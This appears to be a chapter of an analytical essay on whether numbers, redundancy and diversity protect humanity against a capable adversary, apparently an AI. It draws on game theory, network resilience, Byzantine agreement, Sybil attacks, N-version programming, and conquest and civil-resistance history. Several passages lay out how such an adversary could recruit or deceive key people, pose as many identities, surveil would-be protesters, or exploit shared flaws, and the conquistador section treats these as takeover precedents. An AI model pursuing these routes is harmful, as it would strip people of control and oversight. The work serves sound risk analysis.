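So far we have assumed that each target has a fixed chance of falling. But when forces are limited, both the attacker and the defenders have to take them from one place to send them to another. Game theorists study this problem with the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides secretly divide their forces over several battlefields. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it, and each side tries to win as many as possible.

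A predictable plan does badly. If both sides have ten units and one always splits them 4, 3, 3 over three fields, the other can send 0, 5, 5 and win two fields. Good players therefore choose their splits at random, which makes the game hard to solve. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the game to the mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1921 solved it for equal forces and three equally valuable fields. In 1950 Gross and Wagner solved it for unequal forces on two fields, and nobody got much further for more than fifty years.

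The economist Brian Roberson then solved it for unequal forces on three or more equally valuable fields. Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, found how many fields each side should expect to win for any combination of forces. For most combinations, he also found how much each side should send to any one field and how often. Unless the weaker side is very weak, the stronger side sends each field a random amount between zero and twice its average. If the weaker side has *X* units and the stronger side *Y*, the weaker side wins on average a share of the fields equal to

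*X* / (2*Y*)

With half as much force, the weaker side wins a quarter of the fields. The formula applies when *X*/*Y* is more than 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of fields. If the stronger side has more than *n* times as much force, it can put more than the weaker side's whole force on every field and win them all.

If people had a quarter of an adversary's force and there were 50 fields, they would hold about six on average. That might be enough for the species to survive, but the adversary would control the other 44.

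Random play also offers some protection against a more intelligent opponent. The weaker side can expect at least its share even if the opponent knows exactly how it randomises, so the opponent can't reduce that share by thinking harder. But surveillance would weaken this protection, because an opponent that could see where the forces had actually gone would do better.

Economists have also studied versions in which the defender has to hold every front. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, found that a defender with many fronts can expect to gain nothing, even if it has an advantage at each of them, and will sometimes surrender without a fight. In their model, each side's chance of winning a front depends on its share of the effort there. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, work out exactly when the defender's expected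 gain is zero if neither side has an advantage. If winning is worth five times as much to the defender as to the attacker, this happens with six or more fronts. With 51 fronts, the defender fights only one time in ten.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, compare both kinds of defence in a model where the larger force at a target always wins. They measure the defender's relative strength by how much winning is worth to it relative to what it is worth to the attacker. They multiply this by the number of targets if the attacker has to destroy them all (a best-shot defence), and divide by it if the attacker has to destroy only one (a weakest-link defence). With 50 targets and winning worth the same to both sides, the attacker doesn't attack at all 98% of the time in the best-shot case, and the defender leaves everything undefended 98% of the time in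 the weakest-link case.

In the same model, producing force more cheaply has the same effect as valuing victory more, so an adversary whose forces cost a fiftieth as much would cancel the advantage of 50 refuges. As in Lanchester's linear law, offsetting an advantage in numbers takes an equally large advantage in skill.

The results about surrender are less relevant to people facing extinction. A defender in these models gives up because it would rather save its resources, but people who expected to die would have little reason to save theirs. They would still have to spread those resources over every place the adversary might attack, though.

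Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta also tested the theory with 96 students, who attacked or defended four targets for money. In one version, each side's chance of winning a target equaled its share of the total spent on that target. The theory predicts that attackers in this version will go for all four targets, but the students did so less than a quarter of the time, and more than half the time they attacked at most one. They seem to have noticed without prompting that they needed to win only one target.

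### Which contest do humans face?

Survival of the species is a best-shot contest, because one group that can sustain itself is enough. Keeping dangerous power out of an adversary's hands is closer to a weakest-link contest, because it fails if the adversary deceives or recruits anyone who controls such power or knows how to obtain it. Keeping control of society falls somewhere between the two, because people could still govern themselves after losing many institutions, but not after losing nearly all of them.

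Having many people can protect against one kind of attack and make another easier. If 50 engineers know how to restart a power station, that knowledge is lost only if all 50 die. If the same engineers also know the password to its controls, an attacker needs only one of them to reveal it.

Suppose an adversary tries to recruit everyone who holds some dangerous power, and each holder has a one in a thousand chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 26% with 300 holders and 95% with 3,000. An adversary that could hold thousands of conversations at once could easily approach them all.

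Requiring two people to act together can greatly reduce this risk. If the 3,000 holders work in 1,500 fixed pairs, and the attacker has to win over both members of a pair independently, the chance of at least one success falls from 95% to about 0.15%. But one forged order might fool both members. If whatever deceives one always deceives the other, the chance falls only to about 78%.

Numbers also affect how hard people try. Hirshleifer argued that communities come closer to providing enough of a shared good in the weakest-link case, where one person's neglect can ruin everyone's effort. He thought this helps explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. In the best-shot case, everyone can hope that somebody else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) that people leave more of the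 work to others in the best-shot case. A world with many countries could therefore end up with very few refuges, because each country would benefit from a refuge that another had paid for. Willingness to help also does not protect against deception, since people who have been fooled may think they are doing their duty.

### Numbers as a liability

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, takes this further. A superintelligence can harm people only through things it can use, such as weapons, and humans already control some that could end civilisation. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, therefore treats it as one more member of a group that could already do so. If *N* members act independently, and each has a chance *P* of ending civilisation in any year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting about

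0.693 / (*N* × *P*) years

If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them has done so reaches 50% after 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same yearly chance shortens that time by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the time is 23 years, and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that superintelligence is at most a secondary concern, and that people should focus on limiting the dangerous tools and the software that helps humans use them.

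The calculation is correct, but the comparison depends on how dangerous the superintelligence is. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he counts as equivalent to 50,000 more people. Adding it to the original 3,000 would reduce the 231 years to about 13, and it would account for about 94% of the total risk. Sotos replies that 50,000 humans with this ability are a more likely and more immediate prospect than software that wants to kill everyone. His reply is a forecast about biology and AI that can't be tested with the formula.

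Nobody has measured *P* for humans either. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low, but with 3,000 people at that rate, the chance of getting through fifty years without a catastrophe would be 86%. At ten times the rate, it would still be 22%. A few decades of survival are therefore only weak evidence of which rate is closer to the truth.

The assumption of independence is harder to justify when the adversary is capable. Sotos mentions a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a superintelligence recruits or tricks human accomplices, but his formula has no term for this. If the superintelligence's persuasion made each of the 3,000 people ten times as likely to end civilisation, the 231 years would fall to 23, as if there were 30,000 such people. The added danger would grow with the number of people it could influence, so having many dangerous humans would be a reason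 to worry more about the AI.

Sotos measures the harm in years of expected life lost, which makes any new danger look smaller when the existing ones are large. He points out that if humans already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. This is a sensible reason to deal with the larger danger first. But if people succeeded in reducing it, a superintelligence could add much more to the risk.

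Sotos advises reducing the number of people who can end civilisation, or the chance that any of them will. This advice is sound whichever danger is greater, because it also leaves an adversary with fewer people to recruit and fewer tools to take over. He adds that even a brilliant machine might need physical things that take time to make, which would give people a chance to stop it.

The formula also treats the collapse of civilisation and the extinction of the species as the same outcome. A person who caused a collapse might be unable to reach the survivors, but an adversary that outlasted the collapse could attack them repeatedly. The formula would also show no loss if an AI took control while keeping civilisation running.

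## What does redundancy protect against in computer networks?

If every message in a communications network passes through one central exchange, an attacker can disable the network by destroying that exchange. If messages can take any surviving route, the attacker has to destroy most of the network. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, worked out how to build a network with no centre that could keep working after a nuclear attack. His aim in *On Distributed Communications* (1964) was to make the enemy "pay the price of destroying n of n stations", which is a best-shot defence.

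He counted a station as a survivor only if it was intact and could still reach the largest group of intact stations. By that measure, if everyone in a country survived but their towns were cut off from one another, almost none of them would count as survivors. The measure is therefore better suited to loss of control than to extinction.

### Spare links

Baran measured a network's redundancy by comparing its number of links with the smallest number that could join all its stations. Joining 324 stations takes at least 323 links, which he called redundancy level one. Level three has three times as many links, or 969, which gives each station about six neighbours. He simulated attacks on a square grid of 324 stations, each equally likely to be destroyed. At level three, the network withstood very heavy attacks with hardly any surviving stations cut off. Raising redundancy beyond level three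 or four added little protection.

The simulations also showed that as attacks grew heavier, a network held together up to a certain level and then quickly fell apart. A society might likewise cope well with heavy losses and still be close to breaking up.

In one of Baran's examples, an enemy twice fires 1,000 weapons at 1,000 stations, one at each, and each weapon has an even chance of destroying its target. The first salvo destroys about 500 stations. The second destroys only about 250 more, leaving 250, because half its weapons are aimed at stations already destroyed. If the enemy could see which stations had survived the first salvo, it could fire two weapons at each of them, leaving only about 125.

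Spare links help only if the network can use them after the damage. Baran also simulated a network in which each pair of stations had three separate routes chosen in advance. It did much worse, because a break in each of the three routes cut the pair off even when other routes remained. In his own design, each station would pass a message along the best link available at that moment, using recent traffic to judge which links were working. Messages would travel in standard blocks, much like today's internet packets.

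Baran's network design is the strongest engineering case for relying on many dispersed units. He planned to build a reliable network from cheap, unreliable parts, and in his simulations even links that were down half the time did little harm as long as the stations worked. But he assumed that no station mattered much more than another, that damaged stations simply stopped transmitting, and that whatever destroyed one station would not destroy them all.

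### Networks with hubs

Many real networks have a few hubs with many links, while most members have only one or two. This can happen without planning if newcomers tend to link to members that already have many links. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared a computer-generated network of this kind with one whose members all had roughly the same number of links. Each network had 10,000 members and 20,000 links.

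Researchers measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two members in a network with hubs and in one without. In the network with hubs, removing 5% of members at random did not change this number, because most of those removed had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the network without hubs, removing the members with the most links had about the same effect as removing members at random.

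They then ran the same test on a map of the internet with 6,209 members, each a whole network such as an internet provider's. Removing 2.5% of the members at random did not change the average path length between members, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Removing the best-connected 3% or so, fewer than 200 members, broke the mapped internet into fragments. It had about twice the minimum number of links needed to connect its members, but too many of those links ran through the same members.

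The map is more than 25 years old, and the test left out repairs. Knocking out an entire provider would also be much harder than destroying one machine. The result is therefore better evidence about hubs in general than about how fragile today's internet is. The result also suggests that everyday accidents are weak evidence that no single loss would be fatal to humanity, because such accidents seldom hit the most important hubs.

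### Members that lie

A captured station might keep sending messages, and send different ones to different neighbours. Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their story, a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. Engineers call a system that can do this Byzantine fault tolerant.

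If one of three generals is a traitor, they can't guarantee that loyal lieutenants will obey a loyal commander and also act alike under a disloyal one. Suppose the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second tells him that the commander's order was to retreat. The second lieutenant may be lying, in which case the first must obey his loyal commander and attack. But the commander may instead be a traitor who gave them different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell which, so he has to attack in both cases. For the same reason, a loyal second lieutenant who is ordered to retreat has to retreat. If a disloyal commander sends these two orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

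With a fourth general, the problem has a solution. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, at least two of the three orders each loyal lieutenant knows about are still correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three orders and make the same decision.

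In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* liars. Lamport and his colleagues showed that three generals can't cope with one traitor. If 3*f* members were enough, the three generals could do so by each playing the parts of *f* members and following the larger group's method.

The table shows how many messages their original method needs.

| Members | Liars the group can withstand | Messages for one decision |
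|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 156 |
| 10 | 3 | 3,609 |

Computer scientists have since found methods that need far fewer messages, but liars must still make up less than one third of the group. A group of a billion could withstand more than 300 million liars, which would take an adversary a great deal of work to recruit one at a time. However, these methods guarantee only that honest members agree. If the commander is a traitor or is mistaken, they may all agree on a disastrous order.

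Signatures that nobody can forge would remove the one-third limit. A lieutenant could no longer misreport the commander's order, because he would have to show the signed original. The lieutenants could also catch a commander who had signed two different orders by comparing them. Agreement would then be possible with any number of traitors. But Lamport and colleagues note that if a malicious intelligence is operating the faulty machine, preventing forgery "becomes a cryptography problem".

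### One adversary posing as many

The one-third limit is useful only if each apparent member is a separate party. If 100 honest computers make decisions by voting over a network, an adversary that adds 50 false identities controls a third of the group, one member more than the guarantee allows. Douceur, a Microsoft researcher, named this a Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002).

John Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to check identities, one adversary can always pass as several members unless all members have nearly the same resources and everyone checks everyone else at the same time. For example, if each applicant must solve a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for an hour, an adversary with 50 times that computer's power can pass as 50 applicants. If the group checks applicants one after another, even a single ordinary computer can pass repeatedly under new names.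 Having members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs only three members to vouch for it, an adversary with three false identities can admit as many more as it likes.

Greater numbers still help if each false identity requires computing power. Against a million honest computers, the adversary would need the computing power of half a million. But one party could have that much power, even on a few machines, so the group's safety depends on the adversary's total computing power.

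A trusted authority can verify identities, as a passport office does, but it becomes a hub that everyone depends on. People, unlike distant computers, can also check identities by meeting in person. This works well for a committee but badly for a population of millions who mostly know one another through screens. In such a population, an AI that could write and speak as thousands of different people might make a small minority look like a majority.

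### Copies with the same flaw

Majority voting can also fail when every member is honest, if they make the same mistakes. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails independently once in 1,000 runs, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million test cases.

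Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In fact, this happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, the programs had to check whether three points lay in a straight line. Three points do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so working far apart didn't make their failures independent. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They tested versions of only one small program, and concluded that voting may be less reliable than the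 assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs then failed together on 429 of the million test cases, when about 115 such cases would have been expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs, including some by different models in different languages, computed the circle passing through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

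Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure. More than half of all the individual failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. So voting protected well against one unusually poor programmer, but much less well against a mistake that many programmers made.

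A flaw can also reach every copy at the same moment. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update to its Windows software that crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as routine. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread because many of those machines belonged to organisations that run critical services.

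The computers were in different countries and had different owners, but they ran the same program and received the same file. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that its customers' Linux and macOS machines did not use the file, so the update didn't affect them. By 29 July about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). But CrowdStrike caused the outage by accident and worked to end it, whereas an adversary would have tried to stop the repairs.

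### A weakness in shared mathematics

Programs with no coding mistakes in common can still share a flaw if they use the same mathematics. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". Any program that correctly carries out a weak method has the same weakness, whoever wrote it, so a billion devices that rely on that method share a single point of failure.

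According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. They also do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government about the findings and are not publishing their methods. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

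The newer standards are an example of useful diversity, because an alternative with different mathematics was ready before anyone announced the problem. But an alternative protects a computer only once someone has installed it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. An attacker who discovered the problem would have no reason to warn anyone.

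Weak cryptography could also undo the protection that signatures give against liars. If an adversary could forge signatures, honest members would again have to make up more than two-thirds of the group. Even that might not be enough, since the method without signatures assumes that everyone knows who sent each message, and computers often use cryptography to establish that. The companies have not said whether their findings affect signatures.

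### Counting designs instead of copies

Suppose a million computers use several designs, and each design has a one in ten chance of containing a flaw that would let an adversary disable every computer that uses it. The table shows the danger if the flaws are independent.

| Number of designs | Chance of losing every computer | Chance of losing at least one design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
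| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 65% |

The number of computers does not affect these figures, just as extra generators in the same basement gave no protection against the flood. The same would be true of an adversary made up of identical copies of one AI. Adding a second design reduces the chance of total loss far more than adding another million copies of the first.

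Using more designs also gives an attacker more chances to find a weak one. It therefore helps a best-shot defence, which needs only one computer to survive, but harms a weakest-link defence, which fails if any computer is breached. Protecting a secret that every computer holds is a weakest-link defence.

The two programming experiments showed that hiring separate teams does not guarantee independent flaws. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers, rather than leave independence to chance, search for anything that could make all the copies fail together and change the design to remove it. They also mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a mechanical system with triple redundancy.

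Diversity is also expensive. As Shape of Code notes, writing several independent versions of a program multiplies the cost by roughly the number of versions, although AI has made each one much cheaper. People then have to maintain all the versions, learn to use them and keep them compatible. Knight and Leveson therefore expected most projects to duplicate only their most critical functions.

The Airbus A310 controlled the flaps and slats on its wings with two different programs running on different processors. If their results stayed too far apart, the system disconnected itself and the crew could land safely without it. Swedish State Railways also used paired programs in the Gothenburg area, where signals turned red if the two disagreed. Comparing two programs can reveal that something is wrong but not which program is right, so both systems needed a safe fallback. People facing an adversary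 might not have one, particularly if the adversary wants the system shut down.

People already speak different languages, eat different foods and live under different governments, and nobody had to pay for this diversity. But all humans share most of their biology, and many depend on the same software and suppliers. Standardising software and suppliers saves money in ordinary years, so some variety will disappear unless someone pays to keep it. A hospital can preserve a little by keeping paper records and manual controls in working order, but its staff have to practise using them.

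## How have small groups ruled large populations?

Small groups have used divisions between people to rule populations thousands of times their size. Differences between people may keep a single flaw from ruining everyone, but they also give an adversary rivals to set against one another.

### Pizarro in Peru

On 16 November 1532, in the highland town of Cajamarca, 168 Spaniards under Francisco Pizarro captured Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war for control of the Inca empire. Estimates of the empire's population vary widely, but a common figure is ten million, or about 60,000 people for every Spaniard. Atahualpa also had an army of veterans camped outside the town.

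*Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey, 2019) describes Atahualpa's capture as a betrayal of diplomacy rather than a battle. The two sides had been exchanging messages, and Pizarro had offered to fight for Atahualpa against his enemies. Atahualpa gave the Spaniards maize beer, which to the Incas meant that the strangers were now his subjects. He then came to meet them in the plaza with an unarmed bodyguard, while the Spaniards hid in the surrounding buildings. Their small number probably helped them, since Atahualpa is unlikely to have let 10,000 armed strangers settle into one of his towns.

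Better technology made the massacre possible, though guns contributed little because Pizarro had only a dozen and they were slow to load. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* gives far more weight to steel swords and armour, because Inca clubs rarely killed a man in a steel helmet. But swords don't explain how the Spaniards got close to Atahualpa, or how so few of them could govern afterwards.

The Spaniards governed the Incas through the Incas' own institutions. Atahualpa went on holding court as a prisoner while his subjects filled one large room with gold and two with silver for his ransom. The Spaniards executed him anyway and crowned an Inca prince in his place.

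It is less clear how much disease helped. Many historians believe that smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which led to the civil war. But *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the documentary evidence for an epidemic there before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". In July 2026 researchers reported the first direct molecular evidence of smallpox from the early colonial period, in the bones of two people buried in northern Chile. According to CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*, material from the burial site dates to between 1320 and 1680, so the find doesn't settle whether the virus arrived before the Spaniards.

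Whatever killed Huayna Capac, Pizarro arrived in a divided empire. Provinces that the Incas had conquered were rebelling. *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* collects early testimony that two northern peoples, the Cañari and the Chachapoya, supported Pizarro. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as ruler, turned on them and besieged them in Cuzco. HistoryNet puts the defenders at 196 Spaniards and some 500 Cañari and Chachapoya allies. They held out, although Manco's forces wiped out four columns of reinforcements. Spain did not complete the conquest until 1572.

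### Are the conquistadors a precedent for AI?

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that three conquerors set precedents for an AI takeover: Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire; Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca empire; and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He concludes that a small force can sometimes take over a large region quickly with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents', so an AI might not need miraculous inventions. Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' cunning largely to experience. For example, Pizarro could copy Cortés, whereas the Incas had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro.

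Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo replied that disease hadn't helped Afonso, and that even if it had killed 90% of the population, the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered. With the figures above, 60,000 people for each Spaniard would become 6,000. Barnett thought this missed the point, because a society that loses nine-tenths of its people is much less than a tenth as strong. Its chain of command collapses, and the survivors are sick or looking after the sick. Kokotajlo added that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but withdrew this caveat after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

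The doubts about an early epidemic in Peru weaken Barnett's case there. His case is stronger in Mexico, where many sources document smallpox in 1520, though Kokotajlo points out that Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage and won important allies by then.

A bigger difficulty for Kokotajlo is that counting only Spaniards makes the conquests look more lopsided than they were. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defending warriors. Numbers did matter, but Cortés recruited most of his force from the population he was conquering. Kokotajlo accepts that alliances were crucial. He suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers.

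He also denies picking only successes, noting that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But other expeditions failed. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men. He took local chiefs hostage, but none of them ruled more than a small part of the region, so he had to start again with each one. De Soto died in 1542, and about half of his men eventually reached safety in Mexico. Having no single ruler to capture seems to have protected people better than belonging to an empire of millions did.

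### The British in India

Britain also ruled India with very few of its own people, and for far longer. The table uses 1931 figures from Open's *The Un-Indian Civil Service* and a round 300 million for the population.

| Britons in India, 1931 | Number | Indians for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 168,000 | about 1,800 |
| Army and police | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| Civil government | 4,000 | 75,000 |

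Ewing notes in *Administering India* that the Indian Civil Service, the elite that ran the administration, never had more than 1,200 members. Until the twentieth century, its members were overwhelmingly British.

Disease can't explain British rule, because it killed far more British soldiers in India than battle did. Technology explains only part of British rule. Railways and the telegraph helped the British keep India, but the East India Company conquered most of the country before it had either, and several of its opponents had muskets and good artillery.

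The Company relied on Indian soldiers, and Indian taxpayers paid for them. It found both easily because India was divided into rival states, and a ruler who feared his neighbour could ally with the Company against that neighbour. Even in 1880, according to *British Raj*, the standing army had 66,000 British soldiers and 130,000 Indians, while the Indian princes had another 350,000 men.

In 1857 much of the East India Company's army in northern India rebelled. The British won with the help of other Indian troops, including many Sikhs. They then disbanded the units at the core of the rebellion and recruited from groups they considered loyal. They also reduced the ratio of Indian to British soldiers from at least five to one before the rebellion to two to one by 1880. The British evidently saw the Indian soldiers they had armed as a greater danger than the size of the population.

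In his 1909 book *Hind Swaraj*, Mohandas Gandhi wrote, "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them" (quoted in UCLA's *Hind Swaraj*). If he was right, Indians could end British rule by refusing to serve it, but it was hard to get millions of people to refuse at the same time.

### Why the many don't act together

The economist Mancur Olson explained much of the difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a revolt succeeds, the people who stayed at home benefit as much as those who fought. Someone who cares only about the personal costs and benefits will therefore join only if

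*p* × *B* > *c*

where *B* is what success is worth to that person, *c* is the cost of joining, and *p* is how much one more participant raises the chance of success. Suppose freedom is worth a million dollars to you, and joining would raise the chance of success by one in ten million. Your expected gain is ten cents, and the cost may be prison. In a larger population, *p* is usually smaller still. Greater numbers therefore make a revolt stronger if it happens, but also give each person more reason to leave it to others.

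Olson thought large groups could overcome this free riding by rewarding members who took part or penalising those who didn't. Many people also join revolts out of anger, duty or loyalty to friends, which the formula leaves out. His theory is better at explaining why most people stay at home than why some people join.

Another economist, Timur Kuran, pointed out that people living under a feared government hide what they think of it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he called this preference falsification. Each person sees neighbours who appear content and concludes that few would join a protest. The government may also be deceived. Kuran used preference falsification to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part.

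The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that collective action can depend on who moves first. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, ten would never revolt. Of the other 90, one would join after seeing one person protesting, another after seeing two, and so on up to 90. Nobody revolts, even though 90 people are willing to, because each of them is waiting for others to start.

Now suppose a stranger comes to town and starts protesting alone. The person who needed to see one protester joins, which brings out the person who needed to see two, and eventually all 90 are in the street. But if the police take the stranger away before anyone else arrives, nobody joins. The ruler therefore only needs to be able to arrest one person quickly enough, rather than 90.

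Punishment also frightens a small crowd more than a large one. If the police can arrest 100 people a day, they can arrest everyone at a protest of 50, but at a protest of 100,000 each person's risk is one in a thousand. Passenger pigeons in huge colonies were safe from hawks for the same reason. But protesters first have to get through the dangerous stage when they are few, and a more capable adversary might be very good at stopping them then. It could search private messages for the people likely to act first, and learn how many people secretly opposed it while they remained unsure about one another.

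### When people stop cooperating

Mass refusal sometimes brings rulers down. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argue that nonviolent campaigns win more public support and are more likely to make the ruler's supporters and security forces change sides.

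Whether mass protests can remove a ruler depends heavily on whether soldiers will obey orders to attack the crowds, as two campaigns in Southeast Asia show. In the Philippines in 1986, crowds blocked the tanks that President Ferdinand Marcos had sent against mutinous troops. The crews would not fire, and within days Marcos had left the country. In Burma in 1988, protests also spread across the country, but the army stayed loyal, shot large numbers of protesters and kept power.

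Britain had a similar worry in India. Thousands of Indian sailors mutinied in February 1946, and British commanders doubted whether they could rely on Indian troops to put down a wider revolt. The mutiny was only one reason Britain left the following year, as the Second World War had also brought it close to bankruptcy.

In later work on these campaigns, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that no government in the data had survived a campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. This finding is now called the 3.5% rule. In the United States, 3.5% would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a tendency, not a law, though activists often treat the figure as a target. Bahrain's campaign of 2011–14 failed even though more than 6% of the population had taken part,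 and most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth thinks other factors, such as whether a movement can sustain itself, are probably as important as its size.

The rule may also partly confuse cause and effect. In Granovetter's model, people join when enough others have. They may also join because the government already looks weak, so a huge crowd could be as much a sign that a ruler is about to fall as the cause. Counting the people in the street also misses most of a movement's supporters. Commons Library quotes Chenoweth as saying that participation is usually "the tip of the iceberg".

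Researchers also dispute the underlying data. According to *3.5% rule*, the political scientist Alexei Anisin argues that the list of campaigns leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, and that including them would narrow the gap between the 53% and 26% success rates. He also thinks the list overlooks how much some successful movements relied on stones, sticks and burning cars. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have since added cases and corrected errors.

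Chenoweth reported in *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?* (2022) that recent nonviolent campaigns to change a government had the lowest success rates in more than a century. Over about 15 years, authoritarian governments had developed a standard set of methods against them, including limits on assembly and speech. If human governments can learn to defeat mass protest, a more capable adversary probably could too.

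Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a study of 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which democracies began to lose their freedoms. Nearly 70% ended in authoritarian rule, but most of the countries affected later reversed course, especially in the last 30 years. However, those rulers needed soldiers and workers, and they grew old, so the pattern may not hold for an adversary without these limits.

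### When the ruler no longer needs people

Mass refusal works only if the ruler needs something that people can refuse to give. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need, more than elections, keeps governments roughly in line with what their citizens want. States depend on people for taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday obedience to the law. A government that wants a productive workforce has to educate it, and one that wants a willing army can't mistreat the families its soldiers come from.

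Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove these needs one at a time, without any AI planning to take power. Companies would replace workers because machines were cheaper, and governments would automate offices and armies to keep up with rival states. Any that held back would lose out to competitors. As people did a smaller share of the work, they would pay a smaller share of the taxes, and the state would need them less. Elections might continue, but voters would have little leverage over a government whose laws were written and enforced by machines.

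Automation could make general strikes less effective. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has been stable for over a century. If every worker went on strike today, the economy would stop. If machines did 95% of the work, the same strike might cost the government only a twentieth of its revenue. It could still be devastating if the remaining jobs included repairing the power grid, but a government that knew this would automate those jobs next, or pay the few people who did them very well.

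The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that a state can become less responsive to its people when it needs them less. In Bahrain, for example, the protesters were unusually numerous, but the government could do without them. It got most of its revenue from oil and had recruited many of its security forces abroad, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help it.

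The wider evidence on oil is mixed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway stayed a democracy after oil made it rich, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. It also still had human soldiers, judges and civil servants, who could refuse an illegal order.

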